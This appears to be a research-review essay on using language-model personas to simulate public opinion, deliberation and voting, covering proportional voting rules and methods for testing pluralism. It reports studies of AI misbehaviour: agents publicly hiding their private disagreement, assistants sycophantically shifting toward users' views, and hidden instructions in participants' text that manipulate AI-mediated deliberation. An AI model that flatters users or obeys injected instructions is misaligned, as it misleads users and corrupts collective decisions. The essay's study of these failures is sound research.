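The Habermas machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, combines predictions with real votes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, describes the process. Members of a group first write down their opinions. A model then writes 16 possible group statements, a proxy for each member ranks them, and the winner of this simulated vote goes forward. After four such rounds, the real members choose the group's statement by ranking the four winners.

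This lets people make the final choice, but only among the statements that reach them. The model writes 64 statements, and predicted votes eliminate 60 before anyone in the group sees them. If the proxies eliminate a compromise because they underestimate its support, the members can't restore it. An easy safeguard would be to add a few randomly chosen losing statements to the final ballot. If people often preferred them to the predicted winners, the organisers would know that the shortlist was unreliable.

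Chooi and colleagues object to the voting rule at both stages because it can let a slight majority override everyone else. They would give minorities veto power in proportion to their size. Their experiments used opinions and preferences that ChatGPT generated for different personas, so they test whether the method finds common ground in a simulated population, not whether real people share it. They also had a model write the compromise directly, and the result is relevant to any drafting process. The model did well if it was properly adapted to the population, and much worse than their voting method if it wasn't.

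The thesis *Beyond Majority Common Ground in Human and AI Decision Systems* uses simulated people in a similar early role, screening policy proposals with survey-based profiles to estimate how different groups might respond. Screening is easier to defend than a simulated final vote, as long as people can still see some of the rejected proposals.

### Simulated deliberation

Voting on statements leaves out discussion, and Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation might have produced a more considered public view. Developers can simulate deliberation with Plurals, a Python library that lets them give agents different personas, choose which earlier messages each agent sees, and add a moderator that combines the responses. Simulated discussion might improve a draft constitution, for instance by exposing the bad consequences of a principle that sounds attractive, but it might also make the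 agents agree for no good reason.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether agents hide disagreement from one another. It used 100 scenarios, such as a staff meeting about an order to return to the office, with 20 agents in each. The prompts gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and gave the other four agents reasons to support it. The agents stated their views in private, then held two rounds of group discussion in which each speaker could read everything said so far.

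Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the agents who privately opposed a policy did not oppose it in public. In a group where 80% oppose a policy, only 5% to 29% of the agents would therefore oppose it openly if everyone spoke. A developer who read the transcript could easily conclude that the policy was popular.

The prompts encouraged this behaviour by telling opponents that they wanted to fit in and explaining why they would believe they were in the minority. But when YS removed both instructions, the models still conformed 52% to 92% of the time, so the instructions can't account for all of the conformity. The rates varied by subject, from 78% in political scenarios to 96% in those about social relationships, such as wedding spending. More capable models did not conform less.

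The scoring is crude, because a program looked for words such as "harmful" and "makes sense" and counted neutral remarks as conformity. YS found that the program's labels matched human judgements 82% of the time and that it underestimated conformity by about 12 percentage points. The reported rates may therefore be too low, if anything, although counting neutral remarks as conformity is debatable. People also hide their opinions in groups, and no human group was tested in the same scenarios, so these figures can't show whether the agents do it more.

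YS then added a message from someone who openly opposed the policy and asked whether anyone else felt the same. This led to a large rise in opposition in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models, and in none with one of those seven. Adding one dissenting persona to a simulated assembly is therefore an unreliable way to bring out other dissenters. Real groups sometimes change quickly once a few people speak up, which is one of the main reasons for having a discussion.

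A developer can avoid part of the problem by taking private ballots before and after a discussion and never treating the transcript as a vote. If support for a principle rises, the developer should check whether the agents found a new argument or just repeated the prevailing view. But private ballots can't reveal disagreement that the personas never had. In the study by YS, the prompts supplied the opposing views, whereas a simulated population may include no member of group M who prefers B.

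### A direct comparison

The most informative test would be to run the same drafting process with real people and with personas. Huang and colleagues have made this easier by publishing their anonymised votes and code. Researchers could have personas vote on the same 275 statements, recalculate the opinion groups and scores, and count how many principles would enter or leave the constitution. They could then have personas write statements from scratch and check which of the public's ideas were missing.

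One drawback of using the 2023 results as a benchmark is that Anthropic published the finished constitution online, so a current model may have seen it during training and could reproduce its principles from memory. If a simulated public proposed that an AI should be free of jealousy towards humans, for example, the model might just be repeating the published principle. A fair comparison needs a new vote, with the human results kept private until the personas have finished.

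## Counting votes cast by simulated citizens

Developers can also have simulated citizens vote directly, without a reward model or a constitution. The simulator's error then affects the result only through the voting rule, and some rules pass on much more of it than others.

### Ten places to fill

Suppose the developers in the care-home example want a panel of ten people to write the assistant's advice about ageing parents. Supporters of A and supporters of B each put up ten candidates, and every voter approves all the candidates on their own side. A winner-take-all rule elects the ten candidates with the most approvals, so the larger side wins every place. A proportional rule gives each side places in line with its share of the voters.

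| Electorate | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner-take-all | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 445 | 555 | All ten to B | 4 for A, 6 for B |
| Simulator with a ten-point default shift | 545 | 455 | All ten to A | 5 for A, 5 for B |
| Simulator with unanimous groups | 700 | 300 | All ten to A | 7 for A, 3 for B |

Under winner-take-all, a small error and a large one both reverse the entire result, while under the proportional rule the small error misplaces one seat and the large one misplaces three.

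That doesn't make proportional rules more accurate in general. Suppose that on another question 600 of the 1,000 people prefer B and the simulator reports 900. Winner-take-all gives B all ten places either way, which hides the simulator's error. A proportional rule gives B nine places instead of six, leaving A's supporters with one place instead of four. A developer who checks only whether a simulator picks the right winner may therefore approve one that leaves out most of a minority. Proportional rules make the error visible if there are real votes to compare with.

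### Equal shares and Phragmén's rule

The studies of simulated voting use two proportional rules, both of which treat votes as a kind of money.

The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, who can spend their share only on options they voted for. An option wins if its supporters can pay for it together, and the rule starts with the option that costs its supporters the least each. Suppose each place on the panel costs 1 and each of the 1,000 voters gets 0.01. The 445 supporters of A have 4.45 in total and buy four places. The 555 supporters of B have 5.55 and buy five. Neither side can afford the tenth place with what it has left, so the organisers need an extra rule to fill it.

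Phragmén's sequential rule, named after the Swedish mathematician who proposed it in the 1890s, avoids this problem by paying voters gradually. *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules* (2018) describes it in terms of virtual money. Everyone starts with nothing and earns at the same steady rate. As soon as the supporters of a candidate can afford a place between them, the candidate gets in and those supporters go back to zero. If a side has $n$ supporters who each earn 1 per unit of time, it can afford its $j$-th place at time

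$$t_j=\frac{j}{n}.$$

B's sixth place comes at $6/555=0.0108$ and A's fifth would come at $5/445=0.0112$, so B gets the tenth place. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) studies a version for projects with different prices.

*Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (2021) proves that Phragmén's rule guarantees representation to sufficiently large groups that agree on enough candidates. Like the guarantee for slates of statements, this one applies to people's preferences only as the ballots record them.

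### A Swiss budget vote with simulated voters

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras argue in *Generative AI voting* (2024) that fair voting rules make collective decisions resilient to language models' mistakes. They tested this with more than 50,000 voting personas. The final version of the paper appeared in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026.

The study's 363 elections are mostly reruns of a few votes with different models, ballot formats, persona details and counting rules. The votes were the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and two ballots in the Swiss town of Aarau. In 2023 Aarau's residents decided how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs by distributing ten points over at least three of 33 projects, which included a wild bees' paradise and a water playground. An earlier survey had asked residents to vote on five hypothetical projects and to describe their background, politics and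 priorities. Majumdar and colleagues built personas from those answers and had six language models fill in the ballots.

They then compared each simulated ballot with the real one by checking, for every pair of options, whether the persona and the voter preferred the same one, leaving out ties. The table adds a rough calculation of the share of a voter's pairwise preferences that random choice would reproduce. It assumes that each ballot has one choice out of two candidates, two out of five projects, or three out of 33.

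| Vote | Options | Individual consistency | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% | 30% |
| Aarau, real vote | 33 | 5.7% | About 9% |

The personas for the US elections predicted votes quite well, but many of them included the voter's party, which already reveals much about how that person voted. On the Aarau ballots, the personas seem to have done little better than chance at telling one voter from another. The comparison with chance is approximate because it depends on how many projects each ballot named and how the score treats disagreements.

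The results of the count looked much better. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the winners from simulated ballots were on average 69.9% consistent with the winners from real ones. That was 31.6% higher than under the usual rule for such budgets, which funds the most popular projects in turn until the money runs out. Equal shares funds more projects, which raises the score somewhat, and the advantage fell to 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

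Ballots with little information about individual voters still produce roughly the right winners. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the prices of the projects explain much of this. Under equal shares, 1% of the voters can fund a project that costs 1% of the budget, if they have spent nothing on other projects. In Aarau the cheapest project cost 500 francs, so about 18 of the 1,703 voters could pay for it. The water playground cost 25,000 francs and needed about half of them. Cheap projects can therefore win with almost any plausible set of ballots, including a badly simulated one.

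The study's test of low turnout supports this explanation. When the researchers removed 80% of the real voters at random, equal shares still kept about 83% of its original winners. This figure isn't measured in quite the same way as the 69.9%, but it suggests that asking a fifth of the voters would have been at least as good as simulating all of them. Running purely random ballots through equal shares would also be useful, since only the improvement over that result can come from the models' information about people.

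Majumdar and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network to predict ballots from the same personal traits. It was 1.7% more consistent than the language models on individual ballots and 2.9% more consistent on results. The language models still have the advantage of needing no real ballots to learn from, but an organiser who has some would do slightly better with the conventional network.

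### Voting for people who stay at home

The strongest case for simulated voters in the study concerns people who would otherwise have no vote. A simulated ballot for them need not be very accurate to be useful, as long as it brings the outcome closer to the full-turnout result than leaving them out would.

To test this, Majumdar and colleagues took 252 Aarau voters who had completed surveys before and after the vote. They picked out those with little political engagement, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions, since such people often don't vote. They removed these voters' ballots, replaced some of them with simulated ones, and measured how far the result moved back. If $c_0$ is the consistency with full turnout when these voters are missing, and $c_1$ the consistency once simulated ballots stand in for them, then

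$$\text{recovery}=\frac{c_1-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

Simulated ballots helped more when the missing voters were likely abstainers than when they were a random group of the same size. Under the method of equal shares, with 94 simulated ballots for 126 voters with low engagement, recovery was up to 50% higher than for a random group. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. Simulated ballots for likely abstainers mostly restored projects that had wrongly dropped out, while those for random groups more often removed projects that had wrongly got in.

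The gain over the random groups was modest, averaging 0.71 extra projects under equal shares and 0.47 under the usual rule. Simulated ballots did no better for voters with an active profile than for random voters.

The care-home example shows why the effect of representing people this way depends on who is missing. The table is based on the assumptions that the missing people hold the same mix of views as the rest of their group and that the simulator gives all of them the group's most common answer.

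| Missing voters | Result without them | Result with simulated votes for them | Result at full turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 members of group N | A wins, 405 to 395 | B wins, 595 to 405 | B wins, 555 to 445 |
| 300 members of group M | B wins, 420 to 280 | A wins, 580 to 420 | B wins, 555 to 445 |

Most members of group N agree with each other, so the simulator represents them fairly well and restores the right winner. Group M is almost evenly divided, so its missing votes would nearly have cancelled out. The simulator replaces them with 300 votes for A, which reverses a result that was correct without the simulated votes.

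The evidence is also limited because the "abstainers" in Aarau had all voted. This made the test possible, but people who really stay at home may differ from voters who resemble them, and there is no ballot to check them against. Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing abstainers with AI. They consider representation relevant only for people who want to take part but face obstacles, not for those who abstain on purpose.

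### Errors that survive the count

Simulated votes that are wrong in opposite directions cancel out in the count, but Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) found that many errors within a group favour the same side. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, the three researchers, two of whom also worked on the Aarau study, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model vote as respondents to surveys about the same three US elections. The models got about 85% of individual votes right, but for some demographic groups the simulated vote share was off by 10 points or more. Errors of that size can change the winner of a close election, which limits how resilient collective choice is to simulated voting.

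Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because the model repeats the same mistake. Telling the models to be fair didn't help either, and with one such instruction the error for one group doubled. The usual idea of fairness may even be harmful here, since it tends to mean treating groups alike, while a faithful simulation has to preserve the real differences in how groups vote.

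Removing information from the personas was more effective, at least for some attributes. Removing gender reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama. Removing education reduced Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%. But removing race raised the average error by more than 40%. None of these changes reduced individual accuracy. An organiser can't know in advance which attributes to remove, so they have to test each one against real votes.

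Another possible fix is to change what the organisers count. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election using 3,880 people from a representative survey. Each persona had ten attributes, including age, district, income and interest in politics. The researchers asked the model how likely each person was to vote and how likely a voter like that was to choose each party, instead of asking for one vote. For each party, they multiplied the two probabilities and summed the products over all personas, so one persona could contribute fractions of a vote to several parties.

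This "soft voting" reproduced the official results with a low average error, in a country with many parties and a language the models handle less well than English. It directly addresses within-group narrowing. In the care-home example, a model that correctly gives each member of M a 55% chance of preferring A would add 0.55 of a vote for each of them. With 0.20 of a vote for each member of N, the total for A is 445, the correct number. But soft voting leaves a default shift unchanged, because biased probabilities add up to a biased total.

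All four OpenAI models in the Czech study had training data from after the election, which may have included the result. Neruda and colleagues asked the models about the outcome to check. They present the work as a way to explore what models have learned, not to forecast elections. Turnout estimates can also be badly wrong. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of the respondents a zero probability of having voted, which excluded them from the count.

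### A minority that no rule can rescue

Proportional rules are meant to protect minorities, so a minority's share of the ten places is a fair test of the rules' resilience. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 people, 12% of each group (84 in M and 36 in N), reject both sides and approve only candidates who say the assistant should refer such families to a social worker. The other 880 divide between A and B in the same proportions as before.

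| | Voters, real | Places, real | Voters, simulated | Places, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the asker's needs first | 392 | 4 | 700 | 7 |
| B: the duty to the parent first | 488 | 5 | 300 | 3 |
| Refer to a social worker | 120 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With real ballots, Phragmén's rule gives the 120 people the eighth place it fills. Under the method of equal shares, their combined budget of 1.2 is enough to fill one place without help from other voters. The simulator gives every persona its group's most common approvals, and the social worker is not the most common choice in either group. The simulator therefore records no votes for the social worker, so no voting rule can take that support into account.

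If the same 120 people all belonged to one small religious community and the personas mentioned it, they could keep their place. The simulator would treat the community as a separate group, find its most common view and report 120 votes for it. Whether a simulated proportional vote protects a minority thus depends on whether the minority has a label, which is unrelated to its size or how strongly its members feel.

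Soft voting could help the 120 if the model correctly estimates that about 12% of each group shares their view. Adding up fractional votes isn't enough under a proportional rule, because 120 people casting full votes have a claim to a place of their own, while 1,000 people each casting 0.12 of a vote do not. A computer would have to draw a whole ballot for each person at random from the model's probabilities. This would produce about 120 ballots for the social worker, who would almost certainly win the place. The 120 simulated supporters would not be the same individuals as the real ones, but the panel would have the right composition. Neither method helps if the model gives the view a probability of zero.

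### What earlier simulated votes revealed

The first careful comparisons used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are mostly of historical interest. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared the ballots of 180 students in Zurich with 180 ballots each from GPT-4 and Llama 2. The students had voted in an experiment on how to spend 60,000 francs on 24 city projects.

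When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, the students approved anywhere from two to all 24, with a median of ten. The median was five for GPT-4 and seven for Llama 2. This matters for any rule that depends on overlapping approvals, because a voter who approves five projects has fewer chances than one who approves ten to share costs with people they otherwise disagree with.

The way the ballot listed the projects also changed the results. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, Llama 2's new ranking of the projects barely resembled its original one. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but projects from the bottom moved up when they reversed only the project numbers. The models gave convincing reasons for each vote, so someone reading individual ballots would not have noticed anything wrong.

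Personas improved the match with the students' votes but introduced a different error. Students gave only about half of their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, while GPT-4 with personas gave noticeably more, as if everyone voted mainly in their own interest. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made GPT-4's ballots much more diverse, with the average difference between two ballots rising from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with the students' ranking of the projects hardly changed, falling from 0.39 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

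The later Aarau study confirmed that simulated voters are sensitive to the form of the ballot. People's choices were 97.1% consistent between formats such as picking one project and distributing points, while the language models' choices were about 69% to 76% consistent. Changing the ballot may therefore change the simulated voters' preferences as well as how they express them.

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) simulated a referendum. One agent for each of Chicago's 77 community areas voted on 27 transit policies, which combined three levels each of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee. Each agent ranked five policies, and the winner was chosen by instant-runoff voting. If no policy had a majority of first choices, the count eliminated the one with the fewest and transferred its votes to those agents' next choices.

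With GPT-4o, the same policy won all ten rounds. It kept the sales tax at 1% and combined a low fare with a medium driver fee. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that policy won only four rounds, and one with a sales tax of 0.5% won the other six. Whether the simulated vote favored a tax cut therefore depended on the model. The ten identical results from GPT-4o are weak evidence of a firm public preference, because the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which leaves little variation between runs.

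Yan and colleagues also replaced the communities with agents representing an average resident. With GPT-4o, the original winner won eight rounds and a similar policy with a higher driver fee won two. Agents with local data about each community produced the same split. The local data made the votes somewhat more varied but didn't change the winners, so the simulated votes of the 77 communities may have largely repeated the preferences of one average Chicagoan.

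The study can't show whether either result matches what Chicagoans want, because it compares the winners with a transport planning model's recommendations rather than with real votes. Even a match with those recommendations would be weak evidence, since the agents received some of the planning model's estimates before voting. The study also gives each community one vote, regardless of its population.

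*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) suggests that a political questionnaire doesn't reliably predict such leanings. Nine language models voted without personas on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and their positions on a standard questionnaire did not predict the direction of their votes. Nine models are too few to rule out a weak connection, but the result is a reason to check how a model votes by default on actual ballot questions.

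### Proxies that their owners can correct

Proposals for AI voting often describe proxies rather than simulated populations. A proxy votes for one particular person, who can inspect its vote and overrule it, while a simulated stranger has no real counterpart who could object. The Aarau personas were based on real people's survey answers, but those people never approved the simulated ballots, so the personas were closer to strangers than to proxies.

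The idea goes back at least to the physicist César Hidalgo's 2018 proposal for "augmented democracy", in which software agents would let citizens vote on individual policies instead of choosing between parties. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested one part of it with data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between two policies at a time, from a set of 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict the others.

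The models were generally more accurate than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. This is encouraging because it means the models picked up some of the disagreement within each political camp, which demographic personas tend to lose. Adding the predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of all participants' preferences than the sample alone. That estimate covered only the volunteers who took part, not Brazilians in general. The experiment, first reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), measured only prediction, not whether people would notice and correct a proxy's mistakes.

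AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues for going further. Proxies could study hundreds of questions that people don't have time for, so votes could be more frequent and offer more than yes or no. People who rarely vote today could have an equal say. A proxy could vote by itself when its owner's view was clear and ask when it wasn't, and the owner could set how often it checks.

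Whether this works depends on how many owners pay attention. Suppose the care-home simulator casts proxy votes for all 1,000 people and shows each of them their vote before the count. It has misreported 375 of them. If a share $q$ of those people correct it, A's total is

$$700-315q+60q=700-255q.$$

If half of them make corrections, A still wins by about 572 to 428. B wins only if more than 78% do. That is a lot to expect from people who use a proxy because they lack the time or interest to vote, and the abstainers whom proxies would help most are probably the least likely to check how their proxies voted.

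Proxies would work much better if the simulator could detect that it can't predict members of M. It could then ask all 700 of them and guess only for N. B would win by 615 to 385, with just 60 people misreported. But most of the electorate would have to vote after all. Proxies save effort on questions where people are predictable, and on those questions a proxy's vote is also least likely to change the result.

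In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on all legislation, under its owner's control. Lavi assumes that errors and bias have been solved and considers the remaining concerns. Public opinion might swing towards extremes and need constitutional limits. Digital votes could threaten the secret ballot, though Lavi thinks people now care less about political privacy, which is a weak answer for anyone with reason to fear a government or an employer. The most serious objection is that leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own authority to it. Lavi has no real solution to this and defends the proposal as a gamble worth taking.

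Manipulation is a more immediate danger. A company that builds millions of proxies could tilt them all slightly in the same direction, and few owners would notice a small change in their own proxy. Attackers could also try to influence proxies through the material they read. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on AI-mediated deliberation, where hidden instructions in a participant's text can amplify some opinions or suppress others. Human voters can be manipulated too, but proxies that run the same software could all be manipulated in the same way at once.

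AI Frontiers raises a further objection that more accurate proxies wouldn't resolve. People often form their political views by arguing with others and having to make a decision, so a proxy may have no finished preference to discover. Someone who repeatedly accepts a proxy's account of their views may also start to adopt it. The proxy's predictions would then become more accurate partly because the person had changed to match them.

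## Testing whether the result represents real disagreement

Developers who have used simulated people to train an assistant, draft a constitution or hold a vote have to show that the result represents real people. They usually test for one of three forms of pluralism: Overton (presenting the range of reasonable views), steerable (taking on a view when asked) or distributional (giving each answer as often as the public does). A system can pass the common version of each test and still misrepresent the public.

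### Views that nobody holds

The obvious way to test Overton pluralism is to count the different views that a system presents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two measures instead. If $\mathcal O_H$ is the set of views that real people support or consider defensible, and $\mathcal O_M$ is the set that the model presents, then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\mathcal O_M\cap\mathcal O_H|}{|\mathcal O_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|\mathcal O_M\cap\mathcal O_H|}{|\mathcal O_M|}.$$

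Coverage is the share of real views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the model's views that are real.

Suppose interviews about the care home reveal five views: put the asker's needs first, put the duty to the parent first, try paid help at home, see a social worker, and give no advice. The table compares three systems.

| System | Views presented | Views that people hold | Coverage | Validity |
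|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the two main views | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| Lets personas invent views | 20 | 3 | 60% | 15% |
| Draws on a few interviews | 4 | 4 | 80% | 100% |

Nobody in the interviews held 17 of the views the persona system listed, but a user reading the list would assume that each had some support. Counting views would therefore overrate the system, making it look five times as broad as the one based on interviews. Measuring only coverage, the share of real views that a system lists, would also overrate it, because a system that keeps inventing views will eventually match some real ones.

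Both measures require someone to decide whether two differently worded answers express the same view. If a language model does this, people should check its decisions, especially on views unfamiliar to it. The reference set has to come from people, because if the developers had asked the same personas which views exist, all 20 would have matched, and coverage and validity would both have been 100%.

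Tests of this kind are rare. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a real population for comparison. Only four of these tested Overton pluralism, and none of the four checked whether the range of views was right for a particular country or demographic group.

### Answering for the label

Steerable pluralism has an even easier test, which is to change the group named in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. A model might give answers A and B equally often when the prompt names no group, but always give A as a member of group M and always give B as a member of group N. Changing the label then moves its answers by 100 percentage points, though the real groups differ by only 35. If the test gives higher scores for larger changes, this caricature will score higher than a faithful simulation.

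Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the change with the answers of real group members:

$$\Delta_g=D(P_0,P_H^g)-D(P_{s=g},P_H^g).$$

Here $P_0$ is the model's distribution of answers without a label, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when told to answer as group $g$, $P_H^g$ is the group's real distribution, and $D$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. A positive result means the label moved the model's answers closer to the real group's.

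When a question has two possible answers, distance can be measured as the difference between the real and simulated shares choosing A. For group M, the label increases the distance from 0.05 to 0.45, so $\Delta_M=-0.40$ and the model fails. For group N, the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so $\Delta_N=+0.10$ and the model passes, even though no simulated members of N choose A and a fifth of the real group prefers it. When most of a group shares one opinion, a stereotype can easily be closer to the truth than an answer that ignores the group. Developers should therefore report the remaining distance as well as the improvement.

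It also helps to reword the label and to include questions on which the real groups hardly differ. A faithful model's answers to those questions should differ little between groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would clearly fail, since it produced a wide, spurious gap between education levels in Chen and colleagues' test.

### A correct total with both groups wrong

Suppose a simulator reports that 25% of group M and 90% of group N prefer A. That makes 175 people in M and 270 in N, or 445 in total, which is correct. But the real shares are 55% and 20%, so the simulator is off by 30 percentage points on M and 70 on N. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar hypothetical case in which two equal groups swap opinions and the total stays the same. Chen and colleagues report near-human totals alongside exaggerated group differences, which suggests that the problem isn't only hypothetical.

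A simple vote would still pick the right winner here. But developers who used this simulation to build a separate assistant for each group would give both groups advice that most of their members reject.

A distribution of answers can match every group's preferences even if users never encounter disagreement. Suppose an assistant works out which answer each user prefers and gives it. Across 1,000 users, it gives A 44.5% of the time and B 55.5%, which matches their preferences exactly, but no user hears the case for the other answer.

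Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that assistants trained on human ratings tend to agree with users because raters reward agreement. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both shifted readily towards the user's view, and both scored poorly on a measure of whether they changed position for a reason or because the user pushed. A test that uses only neutral prompts would miss this, so some prompts should state the user's opinion first.

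### When simulated people mark the work

Collecting human answers is the expensive part of all these tests. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, notes that researchers without human data sometimes check simulated preferences against other modelled preferences, and calls this somewhat circular.

The care-home assistant trained on the simulated public gives answer A almost every time. Suppose the developers ask the simulated public to compare it with another assistant that always gives B. The simulated public would prefer the first assistant by 70% to 30%, whereas the real public would prefer the second by 55.5% to 44.5%. The first assistant learned the simulator's error in training, so it scores well when the same simulator judges it. If the simulator had overstated support for A even more, the assistant would have scored higher.

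Writing new personas doesn't help if the same model generates their answers. Using a different model may help, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. Two simulators that each predict 95% of people correctly, with independent errors, will agree on about 90% of people ($0.95^2+0.05^2$), while two that each predict only 62.5% correctly but make all the same mistakes will agree on 100%.

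Models from different companies share some mistakes. Comparing Gemini with GPT-5-mini would have exposed their errors about Europeans' trust in other people, which went in opposite directions, but not their errors about interest in politics, which both models overstated.

A simulated judge is easier to defend when it applies an explicit standard than when it represents the public. The GPT-4o judge in the experiment with varied candidate responses could show whether training had moved the models towards a named value, but not how many people would have wanted that change.

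### A sequence of tests with real people

A better sequence is for the developers to set aside some real people and some questions before training. Setting aside people alone isn't enough. If the system is trained on 800 people's answers about care homes and tested on the other 200 people, a good result shows that it can reproduce opinion on care homes, but not that it can do the same for a question it has never seen. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between holding out questions, whole groups, combinations of attributes and later time periods, because each tests a different ability. They also warn that two benchmarks may draw on the same survey, so a question that looks new may have been in the training data.

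Even a perfect simulator won't match the test sample exactly. With 200 real people, the share choosing A would be off by about three percentage points on average through chance alone, and the share among the 60 or so from group N would typically be off by about four. Comparing two samples of real people shows how much difference to expect from chance, which is a fair standard for the simulator.

The developers then compare results by group and, as far as the data allow, within each group. Suppose 385 of the 700 people in group M are men, and that 55% of the men and 55% of the women really prefer A. A simulator that assigns A to every man and B to every woman gets M's total right but removes all disagreement among the men and among the women. Splitting M by gender reveals the error, but the developers can only split so far, because each new attribute leaves fewer real people in each cell.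 Checking how individuals combine their answers to several questions can reveal more without making the groups smaller.

Rare views need a separate test because an overall measure of distance can't distinguish losing a minority view from miscounting a majority. In one version of the care-home public, 120 people want the assistant to refer families to a social worker.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Refer to a social worker | Distance from the real public |
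|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 392 | 488 | 120 | 0 |
| First simulator | 392 | 608 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Second simulator | 512 | 368 | 120 | 0.12 |

Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, can give the same score to a simulator that omits a minority view and one that reverses the vote. Developers should therefore also list the less common views that real people expressed and check whether, and how often, each one appears in the simulated responses.

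The test needs a human sample large enough to include people with uncommon views. If 4% of people want the assistant to give no advice, a random sample of 30 people has a 29% chance of including none of them, and it takes about 74 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A simulator that lacks this view could therefore pass a small test because nobody in the human sample holds it either.

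The last comparison is with a plain demographic predictor, to see whether the simulation adds anything to the demographic labels. Chen and colleagues used a lookup table and logistic regression for this, without a language model. A comparison with simpler personas also shows what the extra personal material contributes.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The researchers used *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset from Columbia DAPLab in which more than 2,000 people each answered over 500 questions. They built a digital twin of each person from those answers, then ran the 19 new studies with 1,784 of those people. The new questions had not been used to build the twins, so this was a held-out test.

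The twins were no more accurate than personas built from demographics alone. Their answers did correlate better with those of the people they simulated, so the personal material helped distinguish one person from another. But the average correlation was only 0.20, according to the abstract on The Living Library, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Park and colleagues' better result with two-hour interviews came from familiar survey questions. A developer who uses twins for something new, such as comparing responses from an assistant, should probably expect results closer to Peng's.

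### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the public constitution experiment, is developing a standard test of this kind. It describes the test in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. The human answers come from its Global Dialogues, regular online deliberations about AI with people from more than 70 countries.

The test gives a model a demographic group and the group's real answers to some earlier questions. In the project's example, the group is young urban women in the United States, 70% of whom find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable, while 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question about bonds with AI chatbots. The score depends on how close the prediction is to the real distribution.

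The project is meant to measure how accurate a model's predictions are, whether they improve when the model is given more information about a group, and whether they are equally accurate for all groups. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, says the results should also show which communities models systematically misrepresent.

The design avoids several of the problems above because real people supply the correct answers, the question is new to the model, and a model that assigns everyone the majority view will score badly when a group is divided. The task is still easier than most population simulations, because the model is given the group's real answers to related questions, which a developer with only census data can't provide. A useful baseline would be to copy the group's distribution of answers from the most similar earlier question, since a model that can't beat this has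 learned little from the other questions.

The model also outputs the whole distribution at once, so a good score doesn't show that it could reproduce the distribution by answering as 1,000 separate people, which is often harder.

Small groups are another difficulty. One question that Agnew reports had 1,023 answers, or fewer than 15 per country on average if the dialogue covered 70 countries. Unless several rounds repeat a question and their answers are combined, the "real" percentages for young urban women in one country may come from only a handful of people. The project's description gives no model scores, and a public leaderboard is still only a goal.

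### What Demographic Pluralism can support

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to estimate public opinion from personas without training or adjusting the system on any human answers. Wu is also the first author of the survey that defines coverage and validity, so it seems fair to judge the method by that survey's standards.

For each question and country, the method first chooses demographic attributes. It always includes age and gender, and a language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity also matter. It then forms every combination of these attributes and removes the impossible or implausible ones. For each remaining group, a model writes a persona and several different perspectives on the question. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective, and the method averages these distributions, first within each group and then across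 groups. In the version that worked best, every group counts equally:

$$P(o)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}P_{ij}(o),$$

where $G$ is the number of groups, $m_i$ is the number of perspectives for group $i$, and $P_{ij}(o)$ is the probability of answer $o$ from perspective $j$ of that group.

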